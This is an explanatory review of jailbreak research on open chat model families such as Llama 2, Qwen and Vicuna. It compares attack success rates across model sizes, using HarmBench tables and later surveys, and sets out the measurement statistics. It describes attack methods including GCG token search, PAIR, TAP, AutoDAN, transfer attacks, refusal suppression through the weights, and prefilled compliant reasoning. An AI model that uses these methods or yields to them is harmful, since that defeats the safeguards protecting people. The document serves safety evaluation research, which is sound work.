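# Jailbreak success within open chat model families of different sizes

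## What is compared and how jailbreak success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Much of the research on jailbreaks uses open chat models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Developers usually publish these models in several sizes. For instance, Meta released Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion weights, or parameters (7B, 13B and 70B in the model names). A family is the set of chat models that one developer releases under the same name and generation, and the different sizes within it are siblings.

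Large comparisons since 2024 have mostly found that a model's size matters less than its training for resistance to jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, but large differences between families. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) ranked training data and methods above scale. Size could plausibly help or hurt, since a larger model may recognize harmful requests better after safety training but may also be able to follow a convoluted attack that a smaller model would fail to parse. Interpreting these findings requires knowing how developers make the different-sized models in a family and what a percentage like "30% attack success" means.

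### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them.

Llama 2 is a convenient example because Meta described its training at length. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained each base model on 2 trillion tokens and chose not to remove toxic material from the text. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. They reasoned that less filtered base models can do more tasks after fine-tuning, such as detecting hate speech, and observed that these models needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. Llama 2 Chat therefore learned to refuse requests mostly after pretraining.

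The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. People write prompts and good answers to them, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. Safety training starts here, with some prompts that try to provoke harmful output and are paired with safe answers. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540, counting both harmless and adversarial ones.

The next step is preference training, here done by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a reply with bomb-making instructions could count as helpful but still be unsafe. In the last step, context distillation, the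 developer puts a safety instruction before the prompt, collects the model's answers, and fine-tunes the model on them with the instruction removed. Some developers also use adversarial training, in which they generate attacks during fine-tuning and train the model to refuse them. The term "safety training" covers all of these steps.

It does not cover the system prompt, a block of text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. This prompt does not change the model's weights, but it can change how often the model refuses. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta ran all the evaluations in its Llama 2 paper with a safety prompt, and that Mistral AI's official code lets users switch one on. A tester who uses the prompt with one model but not another is no longer comparing the weights alone.

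Smaller models in a family are also sometimes trained on a larger sibling's replies. During preference training, Touvron and colleagues drew several replies per prompt from the 70B model only, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the smaller models on those replies. They left the effect of this copying for future work. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the five dense models from 0.6B to 14B, and a 30B model, first train on replies from the 32B or 235B model and then learn to match the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each token. In both families, this training could narrow any gap in robustness between small and large models.

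### The families

The table lists the model families that recur in the research. Developers differ a good deal in how much they say about safety training. Meta described its safety training at length for Llama 2 and again in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Google's in more general terms.

| Family | Developer | Sizes | Base model | Safety training, as stated |
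|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2, same size | Touvron and colleagues: safe example answers, a safety reward model, context distillation |
| Llama 3 and its 3.x successors | Meta | 8B, 70B; 405B from version 3.1; 1B and 3B in version 3.2 | Llama 3 series, same size | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: safety fine-tuning that trades off policy violations against false refusals |
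| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B; mixture-of-experts models at 30B and 235B | Qwen3, same size | *Qwen3 Technical Report*: smaller siblings copy the 32B or 235B model; no safety goal named for that step |
| Gemma 4 | Google | E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B; a mixture-of-experts model at 26B | Gemma 4, same size | *Gemma 4 Technical Report*: filtered training data, plus mitigations during training |
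| Vicuna | LMSYS, an academic group | 7B, 13B, 33B | Llama 1; Llama 2 for version 1.5 | Fine-tuning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared; no separate safety stage |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 7B at first; later 3B, 8B and 14B as Ministral 3 | Mistral's own | *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* cites an optional safety prompt, which is not training |

"Size" in these rows means the total number of weights, although a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for any one token. The 235B Qwen3 model, for example, activates about 22B. Llama 2 Chat has no model between 13B and 70B because Meta trained a 34B model but withheld it for lack of time to red-team it (attack it deliberately in search of failures). Mistral AI's first release came in only one size, so early results for Mistral 7B can be used to compare families but not sizes within a family.

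Different generations of a model family are also not interchangeable. Studies still report on Qwen2.5 (September 2024) and Gemma 3 (March 2025), whose successors appear in the table. Pooling Qwen models across generations would mix the effect of size with whatever Alibaba changed between them.

Developers publish safety figures, but these aren't comparable across companies. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sent the models synthetic adversarial queries and had human raters label whether each answer violated policy. Meta also measured a violation rate, but used its own policies and prompts. Standardized benchmarks are designed to test models from different developers with the same requests.

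### One test, from request to score

Testers measure every attack against a baseline called the direct request, in which they send the model a harmful request plainly. Touvron and colleagues give the example of a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of Llama 2 Chat, before safety RLHF, wrote the email, while the final version declined.

To test a jailbreak, the tester hands the request to an attack method, which turns it into one or more test inputs, and sends each input to the target model. In HarmBench the model always picks its likeliest next token, so that the same input gives the same reply, and the reply stops at 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues fixed that length after finding that it could move measured attack success by up to 30% under the simple string-matching judges of earlier work. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then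 reads the request and the reply and returns 1 if the reply carries out the request and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of those ones and zeros:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful request, x₁ to x_N are the test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to input i, and c is the judge's verdict. Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. A benchmark averages over many requests. HarmBench has 200 plain, self-contained requests, plus others that involve context, images or copyrighted text. Li and colleagues define the same quantity as the number of unsafe replies divided by the number of unsafe prompts.

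The judge's criterion for success affects comparisons between model sizes. Except for copyright requests, HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code would not run. If HarmBench required working code, a 7B model that wrote broken malware would look safer than a 70B model from the same family that complied just as often but wrote working malware, and the difference in ASR would reflect programming skill.

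The number of attempts matters at least as much. An ASR is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the share of attempts that worked, and an attack may make one attempt per request or several hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of repeated attempts in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a model complies with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392.

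The 392 is a real case. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own method, which varies how the model samples its words, against 31% for the rival attack GCG. But the first figure came from the best of 392 replies per request and the second from a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then took Llama 2 7B Chat, widely considered one of the hardest open models to jailbreak, and sent it 160 direct requests 50 times each with the randomness of its sampling turned up high. At least one of the 50 replies counted as a success for 83% of the requests, with no jailbreak at all. (Many of those requests were not very harmful to begin with, as they also point out, so the 83% should not be taken as a verdict on the model.)

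Comparing jailbreak success between two models in the same family is only worthwhile if both were tested with the same requests, number of attempts, judge, system prompt and sampling settings.

### Attacks and the access they need

A token-search attack searches by computer for text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It relies on gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the model's output, so the attacker needs the model's weights. It is also slow, taking 20 minutes on a high-end A100 graphics processor to prepare one test input against a 7B model, according to Mazeika and colleagues. The text it finds often looks like gibberish.

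Template attacks need far fewer resources. The attacker places the request inside a fixed, published jailbreak text and only needs to be able to send the model a message. Every model in the family receives the same input, so their results are easy to compare. However, developers can also read published jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate (ASR) may only show that they trained against those texts.

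In an LLM-driven attack such as PAIR or TAP, another language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. The attack needs only chat access to the target, but it takes many messages, and the result depends partly on how good the attacking model is.

Attackers can also prepare an attack on one model and try it on another, which is called a transfer attack. This lets them use token search against a model whose weights they don't have, by running the search on an open model and sending the result to the closed one as an ordinary message. Chouldechova and colleagues treat direct and transfer attacks as separate conditions that a study has to specify. The distinction matters for siblings because the result of trying an attack prepared on a 7B model on its 70B sibling depends on how alike the two models are as well as how robust the larger one is. If that attack fails, one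 prepared on the 70B model's own weights may still succeed.

A person with the weights can do more than this. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested GCG on two Llama models alongside a method that suppresses the internal signal behind refusals and so needs no jailbreak text. All eight judges they tried scored that method at least 58 points above GCG. An ASR describes how well refusals hold up against inputs, and it is a poor guide to how the model behaves once someone modifies it.

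### How far apart two siblings must be

An ASR is an estimate. A benchmark contains a few hundred requests out of all the harmful things a person could ask for, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different number. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the ASR as a fraction and n is the number of requests. With 200 requests and an ASR of 10%, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00045, the square root of that is 0.021, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.042. The margin is about 4 points either way, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 14%. At an ASR of 60% the same steps give about 7 points, or a range from 53% to 67%.

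The margin on a difference between two models is wider than the margin on either score, because both scores are uncertain. For independent samples, the two p(1 − p)/n terms are added before taking the square root. If the 7B sibling scores 10% and the 13B sibling 14%, on 200 requests each, the margin on the four-point gap is 6.4 points. The data are then consistent with the 13B model being anywhere from 2 points harder to attack to 10 points easier. With scores around 60%, the gap would have to reach nearly 10 points to exceed its margin. A gap between 10% and 14% would need about 500 requests per model to exceed its margin, and about 1,000 per model to be detected four times out of five.

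Testers usually send the same requests to both sibling models, which can help show whether a difference in ASR is due to chance. Suppose the 7B model complies with 20 of 200 requests and the 13B model with 28. If the 28 include all of the 20, the models disagree on eight requests, always in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If only eight requests overlap, the disagreements split 20 to 12, which chance could easily explain (p is about 0.2). The published ASRs are 10% and 14% in both cases, so readers need the request-by-request results to tell them apart.

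Wan and colleagues provide a real example with 520 requests, although they compare models from successive Llama generations rather than different sizes within one generation. Under GCG, a human annotator counted successes on 22 requests (4.2%) for Llama 2 7B Chat and 26 (5.0%) for Llama 3 8B Instruct. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur about two times in three (p = .66 on a standard test), so this evidence is too weak to rank them. The ranking also depended on the judge. On the same replies, one automated judge scored Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, and another scored it as less vulnerable.

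The simple formula is unreliable at very low rates. If a model complies with none of 200 requests, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, would put the true rate anywhere up to about 1.9%. Running five attacks on the same 200 requests produces 1,000 replies, but it reduces the uncertainty by less than 1,000 independent replies would, because a request that works with one attack often works with the others.

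A steady rise or fall in ASR with model size is weaker evidence that robustness depends on size than it appears. If three models in a family were equally robust, their measured ASRs would still rise or fall steadily with size one time in three by chance.

### The expectation from 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to elicit harmful replies from Anthropic's models at 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. The models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types showed a flat trend. This result set the expectation that later studies tested on open families, but it was based on an automated harmlessness score that the models had been trained to optimize. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their attacks' success showed no clear trend with size.

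## The HarmBench comparison of attacks across siblings

In HarmBench (February 2024), Mazeika and colleagues ran the same attacks against siblings from six open model families and scored the replies by the same rules. Earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups, so readers could not compare a 7B result from one paper with a 13B result from another. HarmBench made that comparison possible, and one of its main findings was that robustness does not depend on model size. The published tables support this finding in that they show no consistent trend with size, but they also contain some very large gaps between siblings. The contrast between families also depends heavily on one family, Llama 2.

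### Requests, models and attacks

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only. The researchers had GPT-4 summarize the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They then wrote requests by hand that would break the law or widely held norms, in seven areas ranging from cybercrime to harassment. They dropped or changed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

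There are three kinds of text request, and siblings compare differently on each. The 200 standard requests are short and self-contained. The 100 contextual requests come with a passage the model must use, such as a profile of an invented voter to whom it must write a misleading email. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text from books and songs. The contextual requests are the hardest to satisfy with a search engine. One researcher searched Google for answers to 20 of them and found none, whereas the same kind of search found answers to half of the requests sampled from AdvBench, an older and widely used set.

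The study covered 33 models, 24 open and 9 closed. Fourteen of the open ones belong to the six families with more than one size:

- Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, which Meta trained against several rounds of manual attacks.
- Vicuna 1.5 at 7B and 13B, which has no separate safety stage.
- Baichuan 2 at 7B and 13B, from the Chinese company Baichuan, which filtered the pretraining data, red-teamed the models and used a harmlessness reward model.
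- Qwen Chat at 7B, 14B and 72B. This is Alibaba's first generation, much older than Qwen3, and its training data carried annotations for violence, bias and pornography.
- Koala at 7B and 13B, from Berkeley, whose fine-tuning data included some adversarial prompts.
- Orca 2 at 7B and 13B, from Microsoft, which did not explicitly consider safety when fine-tuning it.

Mazeika and colleagues count 18 attack methods, some of which work only on images. They tested 16 on the text models, including the direct request as a baseline. Six of the 16 are token-search attacks that run on the target's own weights: GCG, a variant called GCG-Multi that searches for one piece of text that works for many requests, and four related methods (PEZ, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt). GCG-Transfer runs the search on four models at once and tries the result on all the others.

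Most of the rest, including PAIR, TAP and PAP, use an LLM to write prompts. PAP rewrites the request using persuasion strategies. In Zero-Shot, the simplest method, the attacking model gets no feedback from the target. Stochastic Few-Shot builds on the Zero-Shot prompts that come closest to working. TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that TAP prepared against GPT-4. The remaining two attacks start from jailbreaks that people wrote. Human jailbreaks puts the request into a fixed template, while AutoDAN automatically evolves the jailbreaks for each request.

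Several of these methods originally relied on a closed model to write or grade prompts. HarmBench replaced it with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, to save money, even though this could weaken the attacks. The attacking model therefore stayed the same whether the target had 7 billion parameters or 72 billion.

HarmBench uses a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to judge replies to the standard and contextual requests. Training started from GPT-4's verdicts, followed by 15 rounds of retraining on cases where the judge and GPT-4 disagreed. The final version agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. A reply counts as a success if it does what the request asked, even if it carries warnings. A reply that only discusses the request does not count, and neither does a vague or very short one. Quality otherwise doesn't affect the verdict. The copyright requests, which have a different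 judge with a much stricter rule, are an exception to the finding about size.

### What the study found about size

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within families, which they illustrated with four attack methods across the six families, at sizes from 7B to 70B. This result went against the expectation set by Ganguli and colleagues in 2022. Because robustness varied greatly between families, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training procedures and data matter far more than size.

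The table gives the ASR in percent on the 200 standard requests, for the direct request and five of the attacks. Each cell lists the values from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family and sizes | Direct request | Human jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B / 13B / 70B | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 34.5 / 28.0 / 36.0 | 7.5 / 15.0 / 7.5 | 5.5 / 10.5 / 8.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 1.0 |
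| Vicuna, 7B / 13B | 21.5 / 13.5 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 90.0 / 87.0 | 65.5 / 59.0 | 67.3 / 71.4 | 89.5 / 82.5 |
| Baichuan 2, 7B / 13B | 14.0 / 12.5 | 31.2 / 36.7 | 80.5 / 87.0 | 38.0 / 66.0 | 64.8 / 71.4 | 74.5 / 89.4 |
| Qwen Chat, 7B / 14B / 72B | 7.0 / 9.5 / 8.5 | 28.4 / 31.5 / 42.2 | 79.5 / 83.5 / no result | 58.0 / 51.5 / 54.5 | 69.5 / 57.0 / 59.0 | 62.5 / 64.5 / 31.5 |
| Koala, 7B / 13B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 31.6 / 39.8 | 82.5 / 83.0 | 63.0 / 70.5 | 81.5 / 79.0 | 84.5 / 86.5 |
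| Orca 2, 7B / 13B | 41.0 / 44.0 | 51.9 / 54.1 | 56.0 / 58.0 | 69.5 / 69.0 | 74.5 / 75.0 | 97.5 / 94.0 |

Under TAP, the ASR rose slightly in four families and fell slightly in two from 7B to the next size up. The average change was a rise of 0.2 points.

Results for the other attacks are similar. The 16 methods and six families give 96 comparisons between a 7B model and its 13B or 14B sibling. The larger model had the lower ASR in 54 of them and the higher ASR in 41, and the two tied in one. On average, the larger model's ASR was 1.6 points lower. Llama 2's ASR changed little even over a tenfold increase in size, averaging 7.0% at 7B, 6.3% at 13B and 6.2% at 70B across the 16 methods.

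This is good evidence against a large effect of size that runs the same way in every family, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The six changes under TAP range from a rise of 6.6 points to a fall of 12.5, so the 95% margin of error on their average is about 7 points either way. An increase of several points for each near-doubling in size would be hard to rule out with these data, and such increases would add up between 7B and 70B.

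### How much of the difference comes from family

Differences between families also account for about 99% of the variance in the TAP scores, far more than everything that varies within a family, including size. The 14 scores average 56.7%, and their squared distances from that average add up to 9,671. When each model is instead measured against its own family's average, the squared distances add up to only 136, or 1.4% of that total.

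Most of that number comes from Llama 2. The three Llama 2 models score between 5.5% and 10.5%, while every other model scores at least 57%, so any grouping that keeps those three together and apart from the rest will explain nearly all of the spread. Without Llama 2, the total for the remaining 11 models is 587, about a sixteenth of what it was, and 124 of that is within families. Family then accounts for about 79% of the total.

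Even the 79% has to be compared with a baseline, because sorting models into small groups at random also explains some of the variance. On average, a random grouping explains (k − 1)/(n − 1) of it, where k is the number of groups and n the number of models. With five families and 11 models, that is 4/10, or 40%. According to an F test, chance would produce a split at least as good as the families' about 3% of the time. So under TAP there are probably real differences among the other five families, but they are fairly small, with family averages ranging from 62% for Qwen to 80% for Koala.

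The answer also depends on the attack. Without Llama 2, the same calculation gives 90% for direct requests and 81% for human jailbreaks, but only 51% for PAIR. A figure at least that high would occur by chance about three times in ten. So without Llama 2, the PAIR results show little sign that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families.

The paper's finding that jailbreak success has no consistent trend with size does not depend on Llama 2, since the other families show no such trend either. The large difference it reports between families is mostly between Llama 2 and the rest. Size cannot explain this difference, because Llama 2 7B Chat is far harder to jailbreak than Qwen 72B Chat. But the other five families are broadly similar, so the results don't establish a general rule that families differ greatly.

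It is also an inference that training explains the differences between families, because HarmBench compared finished models, which differ in pretraining data and architecture as well as in safety training. Two of the comparisons support the inference, since Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 are fine-tunes of the Llama 2 base models and lack the robustness of Llama 2 Chat. But Baichuan 2's developer reported extensive safety training, including a reward model for harmlessness, and under TAP the model scored about the same as Vicuna, which had no separate safety stage. Safety training was evidently not enough, at least against this attack, so the kind of safety training must matter too. Developers describe their training too vaguely for anyone to work out which part protected Llama 2.

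The attacks succeeded most often on misinformation for Llama 2, and on chemical and biological weapons and drugs for Baichuan 2. Mazeika and colleagues took this difference as evidence that training data influence which requests a model learns to refuse. They also trained a 7B model, R2D2, directly against GCG. Its ASR under GCG on standard requests was 0%, lower than that of any Llama 2 model, although TAP still succeeded 76.5% of the time.

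### Gaps between siblings that the averages hide

Siblings can differ in robustness even when ASR does not correlate with size. Of the 96 comparisons between a 7B model and the next size up, roughly 30 show a gap in ASR larger than the 95% margin for two independent samples of 200 requests. If all the siblings were equally robust, about five would do so by chance. The attacks overlap in method, so these are not 30 separate findings, but they are too many to attribute to sampling. In most of them, the larger model has the lower ASR. It has the higher ASR in seven, six of which involve Baichuan 2.

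The largest rises were in Baichuan 2. Its attack success rate went from 38% at 7B to 66% at 13B under PAIR, a gap three times the margin, and from 30.5% to 66% under UAT, a token-search attack. Vicuna's rate fell from 75.5% to 47% under AutoPrompt, another token-search attack. Someone who tested only one of these families could therefore have concluded that larger models are much easier to jailbreak, or much harder, depending on which family they chose.

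These gaps aren't very consistent across attacks. TAP is closely related to PAIR, but its attacking model explores several lines of revision in a tree. Under TAP, the two Baichuan 2 models are only 6.6 points apart, with the larger one again easier to attack. If the 13B model were much weaker, both attacks should have produced a large gap. PAIR may have done unusually badly against the 7B model, since the attacking model's prompts are partly random. The tables give a single percentage per cell and don't show how much it would vary between runs.

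The largest Qwen model looks the most robust under AutoDAN but the least robust under human jailbreaks. AutoDAN's ASR was 62.5% at 7B, 64.5% at 14B and 31.5% at 72B, while the ASR for human jailbreaks was 28.4%, 31.5% and 42.2%. Both methods use jailbreak text that people originally wrote. AutoDAN's lower ASR at 72B holds only for standard requests. On contextual requests, its ASR rose with size, from 62% at 7B to 72% at 14B and 74% at 72B.

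Testing Koala with direct requests alone would overstate how much safer the larger model is. The 7B model complied with 49.5% of the standard requests when asked directly and the 13B model with 29.5%, the largest improvement with size in the direct-request column. Under TAP, in which an attacker rewrites the requests, the rates were 81.5% and 79%, so the larger model was almost no safer.

The clearest sign of a size effect in the opposite direction comes from Llama 2 on contextual requests. Under TAP-Transfer, the ASR was 21.2% at 7B, 15.2% at 13B and 42.4% at 70B. With only about 100 contextual requests, the margin of error on a difference is about 12 points, but the increase at 70B is well beyond that. The 70B model had a higher ASR than the 7B model under 15 of the 16 methods, the exception being GCG-Multi. Averaged over all 16, the contextual ASR was 18% at 7B, 17% at 13B and 24% at 70B,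 while the three models were nearly level on standard requests.

The 70B model may be better at producing replies that the judge accepts, since a contextual request requires the model to read a passage and use its details, and the judge rejects replies that are vague or very short. Meta's safety training may also have covered short, plain requests better than long ones with a context, and the largest model may be the most likely to comply with a plausible-looking task. The HarmBench results cannot separate these explanations.

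Neither explanation applies to every family, because Qwen showed the opposite pattern. On contextual requests, Qwen 72B Chat had a lower ASR than the 7B model under seven of the ten methods tested on both, and under PAIR the ASR fell from 80% to 56%. In the only other family with a model of around 70B, that model was easier to attack than its smallest sibling on these requests.

### Why copyright requests are an exception

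Mazeika and colleagues name one exception to their finding. On copyright requests, the ASR rises in the largest models. The table gives this ASR in percent for direct requests and for TAP.

| Family and sizes | Direct request | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B / 13B / 70B | 0 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 9 / 11 |
| Vicuna, 7B / 13B | 2 / 9 | 1 / 10 |
| Baichuan 2, 7B / 13B | 2 / 4 | 3 / 6 |
| Qwen Chat, 7B / 14B / 72B | 4 / 10 / 26 | 4 / 12 / 27 |
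| Koala, 7B / 13B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Orca 2, 7B / 13B | 3 / 7 | 1 / 7 |

This happens because of how replies are judged. For most requests, a clear attempt counts as success. But if someone asks for a page of a novel and the model writes something in the same style, it is hard to tell whether it tried to reproduce the text and failed or chose to write an imitation. So for copyright requests, Mazeika and colleagues required the real text. They cut the original into overlapping chunks, computed a short numerical fingerprint (a hash) of each, and compared these with the fingerprints of the reply. The method tolerates small differences, but the model must have memorized the passage and be able to recite it, which they suggest the smaller models can't do.

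The numbers fit that explanation. TAP got 27% on Qwen 72B Chat and the direct request got 26%, so the limit seems to be how much copyrighted text the model has memorized, not its refusals. The same seems true of Vicuna, where TAP adds at most one percentage point. But TAP raised the ASR of Llama 2 13B from 1% to 9% and that of the 70B model from 2% to 11%, so both had apparently memorized some of the text and refused direct requests for it. The 7B model reached only 1% even under TAP.

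HarmBench also reports a combined ASR for all 400 text requests, a quarter of which are copyright requests. Under TAP, the ASR on the 300 standard and contextual requests is 69.3% for Qwen 7B Chat and 58.0% for Qwen 72B Chat. The combined figures are much closer, at 53.0% and 50.2%, because the 72B model refused more of the ordinary harmful requests but recited more copyrighted text. Comparisons between siblings are therefore clearer when copyright requests are left out or reported separately.

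### Limits of the design

Four of the six families have only two sizes, 7B and 13B. That is less than a doubling, and two sizes are too few to tell a trend from a difference particular to those models. Only Llama 2 and Qwen reach about 70B, so any claim about a tenfold increase in size depends on those two families. On contextual requests, their attack success rates change in opposite directions as size increases.

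The tables also have no results on Qwen 72B Chat or Mixtral 8x7B for any of the six token-search attacks that use the target's own weights, including GCG, the strongest attack in the study against Llama 2. Llama 2 70B Chat is therefore the only open model of around 70B with a GCG score. Its score is 36.0%, compared with 34.5% for the 7B model. This comparison is the study's only direct evidence on whether a much larger model resists token search better, and it suggests no difference.

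Mixtral is a poor sibling to compare with Mistral 7B because it is a mixture-of-experts model and the two come from different releases (version 0.1 for Mixtral and 0.2 for Mistral 7B). TAP had a higher attack success rate on Mixtral (84.9%) than on Mistral 7B (78.0%), but human jailbreaks had a lower one on Mixtral (60.9%) than on Mistral 7B (71.1%).

The only token-search result for Qwen 72B comes from GCG-Transfer, an attack prepared on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. It isn't really a transfer attack for those four models, because the search used their own weights, so their scores should not be compared directly with those of other models. The ASR for Qwen was 48.4% at 7B, 46.0% at 14B and 36.6% at 72B. The lower ASR at 72B could mean that the model is more robust, or only that it is less like the 7B and 13B models used to prepare the attack.

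Transferred attacks can greatly understate a model's weakness to token search. On Llama 2 70B, GCG-Transfer succeeded 15.2% of the time, slightly less than on the 7B model (16.8%), but GCG run on the 70B model's own weights had an ASR of 36.0%. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar gap, with around 80% under GCG and less than 50% under GCG-Transfer, so the 72B model's ASR under GCG may well be much higher than the 36.6% measured with GCG-Transfer.

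Running an attack on a model's own weights doesn't always give a higher ASR, though. On Orca 2 7B, GCG-Transfer reached 82.4% and GCG only 56.0%. GCG searches with a limited budget and can do worse than text found on other models. A low ASR from GCG is evidence that this search failed, but another search might have succeeded.

A small fraction of test cases had also not finished generating at release because of problems with certain models, according to the notes to *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), the dataset that accompanied the study. For example, the 42.4% for Llama 2 70B under TAP-Transfer corresponds to 42 of 99 contextual requests. Gaps of this size are too small to affect the comparisons between siblings.

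### Later use of the benchmark

All six families date from 2023, and the attacks come from papers published between 2019 and January 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which led the original work, planned no follow-up, according to *Expanding HarmBench*, an Alignment Forum post by people who wanted to extend the benchmark.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, supports a narrower version of the claim about size. It covers several model families and attacks on classification tasks, where a model sorts texts into categories. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but they used more computing power for the same gain. Size may therefore affect how well safety training works, which HarmBench cannot test because it compares finished chat models.

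HarmBench's requests are still in use, but often without the attacks. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the 400 text requests directly to models and scores the replies with its own safety classifier. A Stanford catalogue of benchmarks lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A HarmBench score from that leaderboard measures how often a model refuses when asked plainly. As Koala's two sizes showed, siblings can differ by 20 points on that measure and still be almost equally easy to jailbreak.

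## Surveys that put one fixed set of prompts to many families

Some surveys collect all their prompts in advance and send the same ones to every model. Most of the attacks in HarmBench, including GCG and PAIR, instead adapt to their target, so two models in the same family rarely receive the same text. With fixed prompts, a gap between those models can't come from an attack that happened to adapt better to one of them. Researchers also don't have to prepare new prompts for each target, which makes it practical to test dozens of models.

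These surveys miss the worst case, because an attacker with time can look for another prompt if a fixed one fails. In HarmBench, GCG text prepared on smaller models worked less than half as often against Llama 2 70B Chat as text prepared on that model itself.

In fixed-prompt surveys, as in HarmBench, larger models in a family are not reliably safer than smaller ones. The surveys' best evidence about training comes from successive releases of about the same size, whose results can differ by 40 points or more.

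### One request in many wordings

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran an early survey of this type, *SORRY-Bench*. They sorted the requests in ten older datasets into 44 topics and found the coverage very uneven, with over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Their own set has ten requests per topic, 440 in all. They also rewrote each request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and other languages, which added 8,800 prompts. Their judge, a 7B model fine-tuned on human labels, counts a reply as a success if it contains substantial help, even alongside a disclaimer. A reply that agrees to help but gives no help counts as a refusal.

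One survey tested more than 50 open and closed models. Mistral's models complied with far more of its requests than most other models did, while Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 refused the most. Rewording the requests changed the results considerably, so a family's score depends on which wordings a survey includes.

The success rate also depends on what the developer permits. Nearly every model refused most requests for harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A developer may well want its model to give legal advice, in which case a "success" on that topic isn't a failure of safety training. This complicates comparisons between families more than comparisons within one family, where the models presumably follow the same policy.

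With 440 requests, two models from the same family that score around 30% must differ by about 6 percentage points before the gap exceeds its margin of error. On a single topic, with ten requests, the gap would have to be around 40 points, so the benchmark can compare models within a family overall but not topic by topic.

### How the Huawei survey works

Li and colleagues at Huawei used these prompts in a much larger survey. They tested 32 open models with 3B to 235B parameters, from 13 families, on five datasets.

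| Dataset | Prompts | Jailbreaks already in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | None |
| XSTest | 450, of which 250 are harmless | None |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | None |
| SORRY-Bench, March 2025 version | 9,236 | 20 rewordings |
| StrongReject | 11,573 | 36 methods |

The 56 methods include template attacks, ciphers and GCG text found on other models. Role-play, prompt injection and the GCG text worked best.

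Li and colleagues then added two attacks of their own. For each request, a language model writes the opening of a train of thought in which the decision to comply has already been made, and every target model gets the same text. The suffix attack puts this text at the end of the user's message. The prefix attack puts it at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it. Ordinary chat users can't do that, but anyone who runs the weights can, and so can customers of some commercial services.

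Each attack has a weaker and a stronger version, so with the unmodified prompts there are five settings. Ten of the models can answer with or without thinking first, and Li and colleagues tested these in both modes at every setting. The total of 4.6 million calls they report matches one call per prompt and setting, so each model apparently had one attempt at each prompt. They ran every model with its developer's recommended sampling parameters, so the randomness of the replies varied between models even though the prompts were identical.

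The judge is Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba. For models that think before answering, a reply counts as unsafe if either the thoughts or the final answer is unsafe. This can penalize a model for considering a request before refusing it. The classifier rated one such refusal by GPT-OSS 20B "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%.

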